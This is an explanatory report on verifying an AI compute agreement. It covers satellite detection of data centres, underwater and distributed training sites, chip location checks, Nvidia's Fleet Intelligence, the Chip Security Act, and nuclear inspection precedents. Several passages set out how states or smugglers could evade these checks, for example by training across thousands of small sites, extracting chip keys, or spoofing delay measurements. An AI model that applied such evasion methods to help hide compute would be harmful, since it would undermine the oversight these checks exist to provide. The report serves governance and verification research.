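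Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their boundary comes from one analysis, and that smaller sites might be detectable with more effort or secret capabilities. For now, 10 MW is best treated as a size at which somebody has shown that detection can work. Some larger sites may still be missed.

### What Epoch's catalogue shows about open sources

Epoch AI's data centre catalogue is in effect a practical test of how many chips outsiders can locate. At its launch in November 2025, the catalogue covered 13 large American sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered, or around 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten still use that percentage, but it is out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the catalogue covered 86 sites,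 with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity.

The share nearly tripled in ten months, so the 15 per cent must have reflected how far Epoch had got with its research more than any limit on what open sources can find. Companies were also building ever larger sites, which may have helped raise the share. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists Colossus 2, also in Memphis, at over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than two-fifths of the total for the 13 original sites.

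This is encouraging for anyone who wants to check declarations about big sites, but it is much weaker evidence about hidden ones. If the world's stock were still 20.2 million H100-equivalents, 44 per cent of it spread over 86 sites would average about 100,000 per site. The stock has grown since, so the average entry is at least ten times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become difficult.

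Epoch AI also finds candidates through public information, such as company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, as well as through satellite images. It then uses further images and permits to work out the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes one entry in which Epoch concluded, partly from Musk's tweets, that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running. A hidden project lacks the good reasons to advertise its data centre that a company has when it is raising money or hiring.

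The catalogue leans heavily towards the United States, with 14 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. This partly reflects where the chips are, but American permits and local news also make sites there easier to study. Chinese inspectors could learn a lot about American data centres remotely. They would still have trouble with an American military site, or with picking out an undeclared data centre among the country's many large buildings. American inspectors looking at China would have fewer sites to consider but less paperwork to help them.

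### Underwater and underground sites

A state might try to hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine whether anyone could run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They conclude that a rich state could probably do it, at great cost and with long delays, but would have easier options on land.

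Existing underwater data centres are far smaller than a large AI cluster. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. It drew 240 kW and used no AI chips of the kind at issue here. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much. Power cables can carry that load and seawater is an excellent coolant, so neither power nor cooling is the main difficulty.

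A sealed underwater data centre would be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians on land can often fix a fault by reseating a connector or cleaning a fibre, but nobody can do that inside a sealed capsule. Fewer than 1 per cent of Natick's servers failed, about an eighth of the normal rate, partly because the capsule was filled with dry nitrogen. The nitrogen would not help much with faulty optical connections, which Teague and colleagues consider the worst problem. The operator would have to install a great deal of spare equipment or keep bringing capsules to the surface.

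Once the capsules are running, they are hard to detect. Heat from the chips warms the surrounding water, and the change in temperature is roughly:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

In one calm-water case, 150 MW of heat warms the water by about 0.7°C, which might be noticeable. In most open coastal waters, the current spreads the heat enough that the change is smaller than natural variation. The electrical equipment also hums at a steady pitch, but wind farms and offshore platforms do too, so detecting the hum would not prove that the source was a data centre. A listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect it, usually inside the state's territorial waters.

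Teague and colleagues therefore have more confidence in monitoring the construction. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to making large pressure-proof capsules. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships, and repeated repairs would attract attention later. Monitoring construction would not help if the state had laid its cables before the agreement began, or if the work looked like an ordinary commercial project.

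More worryingly, Teague and colleagues judge that underground sites would be much easier to maintain, and that a data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to set up. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use ground sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that these sensors must be near the suspected site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country.

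### Tracking chips instead of buildings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development, would rather track chips than search for buildings. Inspectors who follow each chip from the factory will find the data centre it goes to, even if the building is too small or too well disguised to look unusual in satellite images.

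Barnett, who works at MIRI, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than finding chips that have already been sold. He finds it somewhat reassuring that most of the world's AI computing capacity is in relatively few large data centres, which makes the bulk of it easy to locate. But the rest could be enough for a large hidden training run. The likely gaps he names are smuggled chips, chips in military data centres and stockpiles that a state built up before signing an agreement.

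The search for buildings is therefore best seen as a backstop for chips that were never in the records or have disappeared from them. This backstop has a serious weakness because the owner can spread the chips across several buildings.

### Training spread over many small sites

In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so the links between them have to be extremely fast. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes, average the changes and resume training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that links of under 100 megabits a second could be enough, which is thousands of times slower than those inside a modern data centre and within reach of a household internet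 connection.

Rahman, who is also at MIRI, modelled what a well-funded developer could do under MIRI's own draft agreement. The draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, so he assumed every site stayed at or below that size. He also assumed training could last about two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangements he found for passing three compute thresholds. Its last column gives the size of a well-planned run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

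| Threshold | Where it comes from | Number of sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent well-planned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The cost rises about 120-fold between the last two rows, although the threshold rises only tenfold. Copies of the model trained separately tend to diverge, and averaging many of them wastes much of the work. A small site also lacks the memory to hold a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient. To pass the 10²⁶ threshold, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but only about 8 per cent of that computation would contribute to the model's quality. Spreading chips out is therefore better suited to breaking a rule about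 training size than to building the best possible AI system.

MIRI's original definition of a cluster considered only the chips' speed and how they were connected, so a developer could use slower chips with plenty of memory to fit a much larger model into an unregistered site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster above either limit would have to register, but ordinary research workstations, with four to eight chips, would remain exempt.

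According to Rahman, the memory limit would force an evader to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. He puts the extra cost of a secret 10²⁵ run at about 50 per cent, whereas MIRI wrote in an earlier summary that the change "nearly doubles the cost". The number of sites probably matters more than the money. Each site needs equipment, power and someone to maintain it, and each extra person might talk. Inspectors who found one site could look there for evidence of the others.

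The limit would be a much smaller obstacle to a government. If the same multiples applied to the 10²⁵ case in the table, a state would need about 170 sites and $46 million, which many states could manage. The plan becomes unwieldy only at 10²⁶, where a fivefold increase in sites would bring the total to more than 23,000.

Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states. He rates chip registries, short-notice inspections and the memory limit as moderately effective against states, and no measure as highly effective against them. Monitoring internet traffic gets his lowest rating against both states and private developers, because encryption hides the content and the amounts are small enough to pass for ordinary use. MIRI's summary is noticeably more confident, saying that the measures together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader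 could stay secret.

Rahman may well also overestimate what evaders could do. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of his highest threshold. He based the main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolates them to thousands. He also assumes that the developer has enough good data and can keep the operation hidden for up to two years. He thinks the general finding is robust but says the exact numbers above 10²⁶ are very uncertain.

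*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically, and cites research in which large-scale training needed only a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines. It also reports a critic named Mueller's view that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. That goes too far for now, because serious training still depends on specialised chips that few companies can make. The objection would be stronger if consumer hardware were good enough for such training.

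Barnett suggests that an agreement could lower the size at which clusters must register. This would cover more of the hidden sites, but inspectors would have to deal with many more small owners, and the system would become more intrusive.

### What open studies cannot show

All these studies rely on public information, mostly about buildings that nobody was trying to hide. Intelligence services have better satellites, intercepted communications and human sources, and can combine them in ways outside researchers cannot test. They may well be able to find sites far smaller than 10 MW. Their successes would rarely become public, since announcing a discovery might expose the source.

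There is just as little evidence about determined concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be excluded once a state actively conceals them, and that the effect of concealment is under-researched. Their finding is a reason not to rely on imagery alone, but it does not give the probability that a site of a particular size would escape detection. A government could estimate this better by having one team plan a secret data centre on paper and another look for the traces it would leave. No government has published the results of such an exercise.

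Finding a data centre may not reveal what it is used for. Barnett expects some states to refuse inspectors access to military data centres, even when other governments know where they are. Satellite images could show that such a site has 50 MW of cooling, but not whether it is running a banned training project or routine administrative software.

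## What security research says about safeguards built into chips

Data centres are hardest to find when they are small or disguised. If a chip could prove where it was and what it was doing, inspectors would not need to recognise the building. Such functions are called hardware-enabled mechanisms, and they can be built into the chip or attached to it. Nearly all of them depend on a secret or component in hardware that the suspected party owns and can take apart.

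### Measuring location by signal delay

Location verification starts with a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a cryptographic key that no other chip has and returns it. No signal can outrun light, so the time this takes sets an upper limit on the chip's distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

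Light travels 300 km in a millisecond through empty space and about 200 km through optical fibre. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure, because radio links carry signals at almost the speed of light.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, which is about 1,900 km away. But a reply that takes 40 milliseconds might come from Beijing or from a building next door with a congested connection, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been smuggled.

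A verifier with several servers can draw a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to disprove any claimed location outside the overlap. It also records a public measurement that a third party can fetch and recalculate, which would help two governments that don't trust each other's results.

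The circles are usually much larger than they need to be, because cables rarely run straight and data waits in queues along the way. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius at fibre speed. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the best accuracy is about 20 miles, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would require accounting for the delay to within about a third of a millisecond. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) predicts only country-level precision. That is good enough for a chip in Malaysia but may not be for one in Hanoi, which is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border.

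Verifiers can get a more precise estimate from records of how long signals normally take, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. But that estimate is statistical and assumes the network is behaving normally, which an adversary can prevent. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that evaders could slow their replies, use unusually fast links or take over a landmark server. The first two do not defeat the basic distance limit, because they cannot make a reply travel faster than light, but an adversary who controls a landmark server can make it report any time they choose.

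Delay checks also work only on chips that are switched on and connected, so they miss chips diverted between the factory and the data centre. They do not show who is using a chip. The operator of a hidden data centre can also keep its chips from responding, which will look suspicious only if somebody keeps a register of the chips that should respond.

Still, the method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide. CSET compared five kinds of check, including video inspections and inventory software, and found that only delay measurement and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more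 than 10 million scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay measurement in any of them. He still called the limitations of delay checks serious and recommended inspections as a supplement.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia developed location software while opposing a legal requirement for it. In August 2025 the company said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Taipei Times, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way past a product's security. That December, Reuters reported in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) that Nvidia had built an optional update that could show which country a chip was in. The update used the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data during processing and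 let a chip prove its identity.

The product, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to a service Nvidia runs. Blackwell and newer chips also confirm cryptographically that they are genuine. The software works on the H100's generation without that confirmation, so for those chips Nvidia seems to be relying on reports from a machine the customer controls.

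Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia has not given a start date. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far. Even if all were recent models, they would be little more than 1 per cent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the earlier world estimate.

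The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared it for the final version, along with the MATCH Act, but it was not yet law.

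According to the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year after the act became law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Both delay-based checks and periodic audits of the buyer's site would count, so the department could implement the act without any chip reporting its location. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which would give owners time to move things. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

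The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed it.

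Other opponents worry more about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the proposal with the Clipper chip, part of a failed US plan in the 1990s for phone encryption that officials could unlock. Supporters reply that the act calls for nothing like it. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying that the text should not be read as requiring kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely.

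The act would provide only part of what a compute agreement needs. It applies to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so Chinese inspectors would learn nothing from it about the much larger stock in the United States. It also doesn't cover Huawei's chips. American companies and officials would collect the results, so another government would have no particular reason to believe them.

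### What each safeguard asks of the chip

Location is only one of the things a chip could report. The table compares it with three other safeguards that researchers have proposed.

| Safeguard | What the chip has to do | What must stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Sign a quick reply to a landmark server | The chip's private key and the landmark servers |
| Remote attestation | Record which hardware and software it started with, and sign the record | The private key and the start-up code that makes the record |
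| Offline licensing | Stop or slow down without a valid licence | The issuer's signing key, the chip's usage counter and the code that enforces the limit |
| Workload reporting | Keep a signed log of its work, such as the operations it performed | The private key, the counters and the logging code |

In remote attestation, the machine takes a digital fingerprint of each piece of software as it starts. A security component signs the list of fingerprints, and the verifier compares it with the list for an approved system. Wisehart (2026), an engineer writing about ordinary servers in *Remote Attestation*, says this establishes the machine's exact state after a restart, provided nobody has made extensive physical modifications. That condition is reasonable for a company checking its own servers, but a treaty inspector could not take it for granted. Even on an unmodified machine, attestation shows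 only that approved software is running, and people can use approved software to train a forbidden model.

Under offline licensing, an issuer signs a permit for a certain amount of computing. The chip counts down that amount and stops when it runs out, unless the owner gets another permit. The chip doesn't need a constant connection. Licensing is potentially much stronger than location verification against a hidden project, because a chip that doesn't respond to a location check keeps running.

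It also gives whoever issues the permits power over another country's data centres, so governments are likely to resist it. Foster has long favoured something similar. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he will propose a licensing requirement next year. The Chip Security Act would only help locate diverted chips.

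Workload reporting comes closest to providing the information needed to verify an agreement on training. But a large run involves thousands of chips, so one chip's log is not very informative, and inspectors would have to combine the logs. Training can also be hard to distinguish from serving a model to customers, because both consist largely of the same multiplications. Inspectors would probably have to compare the logs with the operator's declared program, and perhaps rerun part of it to see whether the results matched.

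### Laboratory attacks on the protected keys

Several tests have shown that an attacker who has the machine can break confidential computing with few resources. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on recent servers that required physical access and less than $1,000 worth of equipment. They extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation, which let them forge reports that looked genuine. They used these reports to undermine the protection of work running on Nvidia chips.

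A few weeks earlier, a team led by KU Leuven in Belgium published Battering RAM, which defeated memory protection on Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost about $50. The attack worked on an older type of memory than TEE.fail did. Intel and AMD responded to this research by saying that their products' security goals do not include protection against physical attacks of this kind.

The keys in the TEE.fail test came from the server's main processor, so the test does not show that anyone can copy an AI chip's own identity key for $1,000. But Nvidia's confidential computing is not designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access, according to a company white paper cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Tee and Happel warn that an adversary with specialised laboratory instruments could extract a chip's identity key. A decoy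 with that key could then answer the landmark servers while the real chip worked somewhere else.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead, so that there is no stored key to steal. No two chips come out of the factory alike, and a carefully designed program produces slightly different results on each. Before selling a chip, the maker would record its results for many random inputs. Later, a server would send the chip one of those inputs, check that the answer matched and measure how long it took.

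Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s, with two inputs and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent. The result is promising, but an agreement might cover hundreds of thousands of chips, which would be much harder to tell apart than 24. Tee and Happel also say they have not yet established whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages, moves or changes temperature.

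The running time may be a bigger problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier has to subtract from the total delay. If an adversary could make the program run 1 per cent faster, the 29 milliseconds saved would be enough to hide a move of about 2,900 km at fibre speed. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary could not prepare for all of them. For now, their method is better at showing which chip is answering than where it is.

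### What a state can spend and a smuggler cannot

A smuggler needs working chips that buyers will pay for. Taking a chip apart to extract its key may destroy a product worth $30,000, and a chip that fails location checks is presumably worth less to some buyers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the Chip Security Act, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that the checks would still deter large smuggling projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

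A government can experiment on chips to learn how to defeat their safeguards. If it destroyed 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, it would spend $30 million, or about 3 per cent of the price of the 32,000 H100s needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The benefit would depend on whether defeating the safeguards on one chip helped it defeat them on the rest.

Suppose every chip has its own key and extracting a key takes a week. A laboratory with 20 workstations would then need about 31 years to extract the keys from 32,000 chips, which would be a serious obstacle even for a rich state. An adversary who found a flaw in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, might not have to attack chips one at a time, because every chip of that model would share the flaw. The adversary could also use a single stolen key to answer for many machines if the verification system accepts a reply from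 any genuine chip. If the system instead requires a reply from a particular chip at a particular site, the adversary has to defeat each one.

States can also cheat without tampering with the chips. An intelligence service could try to steal the manufacturer's signing keys, or recruit someone at the company that runs the landmark servers. Insiders at Nvidia and Supermicro allegedly helped the Taiwanese smugglers for very modest rewards.

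A state whose own companies design the chips may not need to defeat the safeguards. Chinese inspectors would have to consider that the US government could order Nvidia to sign false reports or hand over keys, and American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei. Physically protecting the chip doesn't solve this, because the threat comes from the company that built the safeguards. Both sides would need to examine the chips' design, their manufacturing and the way keys are created, which companies would be reluctant to allow.

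### How inspections lower the requirement

A tamper-proof chip would have to resist every attempt at interference for years, in a building where the adversary could work undisturbed. Nobody has shown that an AI chip can do this. A tamper-evident chip only has to keep a trace of tampering that an inspector can find, so the adversary must both get at the secret and leave the chip looking untouched.

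Tamper evidence is worth little if nobody looks, but inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If they choose chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share altered)^(number examined)

If 5 per cent of the chips at a site have been altered, inspectors who examine 60 have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 1 per cent have been altered, they need to examine about 300 for the same chance. These figures assume that the examination reliably reveals tampering and that the owner can't steer inspectors towards untouched chips.

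Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to do this without visiting the data centre. The verifier picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to send those chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. Operators already replace failed chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one fleet of 1,056, so a modest programme would add little disruption. Under a compute agreement, the chips could go to a laboratory that both sides approved, though a state might well refuse to send any from a military site.

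Built-in safeguards can also improve ordinary inspections. The Supermicro defendants allegedly fooled people who were looking at labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking serial numbers first and then having a powered-on chip prove its identity cryptographically, which a box without a working chip could not do. An inspector's presence in the room also makes it much harder for a distant chip to respond in place of the one being inspected.

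Monitoring devices outside the chip reduce the need to trust its maker. Baker and colleagues' proposals include separate devices, attached to AI chips, that might measure power use or record the data passing between servers. The parties could design these devices together, use simpler components that both can examine, and remove the devices later to check for tampering. They could also attach them to chips already in service. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes a similar approach when it watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and Avellar and Grunewald mention a system that adds lasers to detect movement around guarded items.

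However, an outside device can monitor only the data that passes through it. Inspectors would have to make sure that the chips had no other connections, and encrypted traffic might reveal how much data moved but not what it was. Operators would fear that the device could leak their models or their customers' data. Someone also has to install the device, so it can help only at sites that inspectors know about.

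*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a more ambitious design, which would put a secure processor and the AI chip together inside physical protection and could enforce a range of agreed rules. The device could measure its own location and report only that it was in a permitted area, which would reveal less about a sensitive site. Scher and Thiergart expect that adding location checks to it would take less than a year. They also say a strong version would make those checks unnecessary, because the parties could trust the device to enforce the rules wherever it was. That version has not yet been built, and it would have to withstand attacks from the kind of laboratory a state can afford.

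### Whether the technology is ready

People who call location verification ready usually have smuggling in mind. Foster told Reuters that much of the technology is already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. A former Intel firmware engineer told AI Frontiers that the necessary update would not be much work. Avellar and Grunewald list location verification among the methods that could be in place in about a year. Against smuggling, a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, even if a determined adversary can beat it.

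Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, ask whether a rival superpower could defeat such safeguards. They rate delay-based tracking as highly feasible but expect it to take two to four years. They are less confident about the security it depends on. H100s appear to have some protection against firmware rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an older version that may contain known flaws. Scher and Thiergart think this protection is probably not secure enough and that a reliable system could require new chips.

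The two views are compatible, and the laboratory results fit both. A check that a $1,000 attack might defeat can still inconvenience a trader with thousands of chips to sell. The same check would be a poor basis for an agreement if one party had a national laboratory and did not expect inspectors to visit.

New chips would also take years to replace the old ones. Even if every chip sold from now on were perfectly secure, the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in the earlier estimate would still have only the protection they were built with. Inspectors would have to rely on counting, sampling and outside monitors for those chips.

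## What nuclear and other arms inspections show about state cheating

Inspectors have counted, sampled and monitored nuclear material for more than half a century, sometimes in countries that were trying to deceive them. Their record shows how states cheat under inspection and how others find out.

Most of the evidence on state cheating comes from inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to make any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They could keep uranium and plutonium for civilian use, so inspectors had to check what governments did with material they could lawfully own. Inspectors under a compute agreement would have to do the same with chips.

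### The cheating state that the IAEA plans for

The IAEA quantifies its threat model. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA also estimates conversion time, or how long the state would need to turn that material into metal parts for a weapon.

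| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the processes and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. For years the IAEA applied that assumption to every country, however little nuclear industry it had. The agency now adapts its inspections to each state's capabilities.

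The time a state would need to turn nuclear material into a weapon helps determine how often inspectors visit, because they need to notice missing material before then. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the usual interval as one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive materials. Even a monthly visit could come too late if a state had taken finished metal, so the agency adds inspections at random times.

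The IAEA also uses acquisition path analysis, which lists the technically plausible sequences of steps by which a state could get its first significant quantity, without judging whether the government intends to take any of them. In one of the glossary's examples, a state diverts used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts the plutonium at a declared plant and makes the metal at a hidden site. A similar analysis for chips would have to combine the four routes to forbidden compute. For example, a state might write off good dies as scrap at a declared factory, package them in a secret plant and install the chips in an ordinary-looking data centre.

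Several of the concealment methods on the IAEA's list have close parallels in the evidence on chips. A state can exaggerate how much material it threw away, and a chip factory could do the same by understating its yield. A state can replace real fuel with dummy fuel, much as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with servers. It can also borrow material from another site on the day of an inspection, which is a good reason to check each chip's identity as well as the total number of chips.

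The significant quantity is partly a compromise, although it looks like a fact of physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. An AI agreement would need a similar threshold, measured in H100-equivalents, and would probably face the same pressure to choose a number that inspectors could afford to check.

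### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, the IAEA concentrated on sites that governments declared. Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that the international community expected NPT members to keep their promises, so inspectors only had to confirm what states reported. Baker adds that the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find any secret sites, and thought few countries could build a complete nuclear fuel cycle on their own. Some also considered it politically impossible to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

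Iraq exploited this by working in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre that inspectors were already visiting. An inspector, in recollections published by the US government laboratory PNNL, describes going under heavy escort to only two or three facilities there. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, hid the rest. According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA found nuclear activities at thirty Iraqi sites after the Gulf War, though Iraq had declared only Tuwaitha as containing nuclear material.

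The inspectors could account accurately for the declared material and still miss the weapons programme. Inspectors at a data centre could likewise check every chip in one hall and miss chips in the building next door because they never entered it.

Other governments learned how far Iraq's nuclear programme had got only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which put the IAEA in charge of verifying the programme's dismantlement (Mayhew, 2023). Inspectors now had the right to see any person, document or site, but Iraq still tried to hide what it could. Soldiers turned a team away that June (IAEA Bulletin, 1992), and Iraqi officials cleaned up enrichment plants and destroyed equipment and documents.

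The inspectors got round this with unannounced visits, records of what Iraq had bought abroad, intelligence from other governments and swipe samples, which are cloths wiped over surfaces and tested for traces of nuclear material. Baute says they had uncovered the broad extent of the programme well before 1995. But Iraq denied the purpose of its weapons design centre until August that year, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left the country. The government then handed over large quantities of documents before he could reveal what was in them.

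The Security Council had allowed 45 days for removing or destroying the banned items, but the work took until early 1994, even though the inspectors had almost unlimited powers over a defeated country. Inspectors under a compute agreement would have weaker powers, possibly over a superpower, so their governments should not expect to settle a serious suspicion in a few weeks.

The discovery led the IAEA to start Programme 93+2 in 1993 to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could introduce some measures, such as environmental sampling, under its existing agreements, but others needed new consent from each state. It sought that consent through the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept the protocol must report related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, and inspectors can visit those sites at 24 hours' notice. With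 some exceptions, inspectors can also take samples anywhere else in the country. These access rights are the main nuclear precedent for the challenge inspections in AI proposals. More than half of the states concerned have accepted the protocol, but a government that plans to cheat can decline it.

### North Korea in 1992

North Korea made a more basic mistake than Iraq by declaring material that contradicted its own account. When its safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, it reported separating a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel on a single occasion. The IAEA took samples that pointed to several rounds of separation. In Baker's summary, the IAEA found that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had admitted.

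Inspectors can date a separation because plutonium contains its own clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of 14.35 years and decays into another element, americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again:

share of plutonium-241 decayed = 1 − 2^(−years since separation ÷ 14.35)

About 5 per cent has decayed after one year and 13 per cent after three. Samples from a single round of separation should all give the same date, so different dates mean the operator carried out more than one.

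American intelligence also pointed the IAEA to undeclared sites in North Korea. In February 1993 the agency's board called access to two more locations "essential and urgent", but North Korea refused. The board reported the country to the Security Council that April. After years of diplomacy, North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

The inspectors had done their job within about a year of arriving, but other governments still couldn't stop the programme. The case helped establish that the IAEA could demand access to undeclared sites and use outside intelligence to choose them. It also shows why the first declaration is worth checking thoroughly, since a state that invents a history for its stock has to make every record and sample agree with it.

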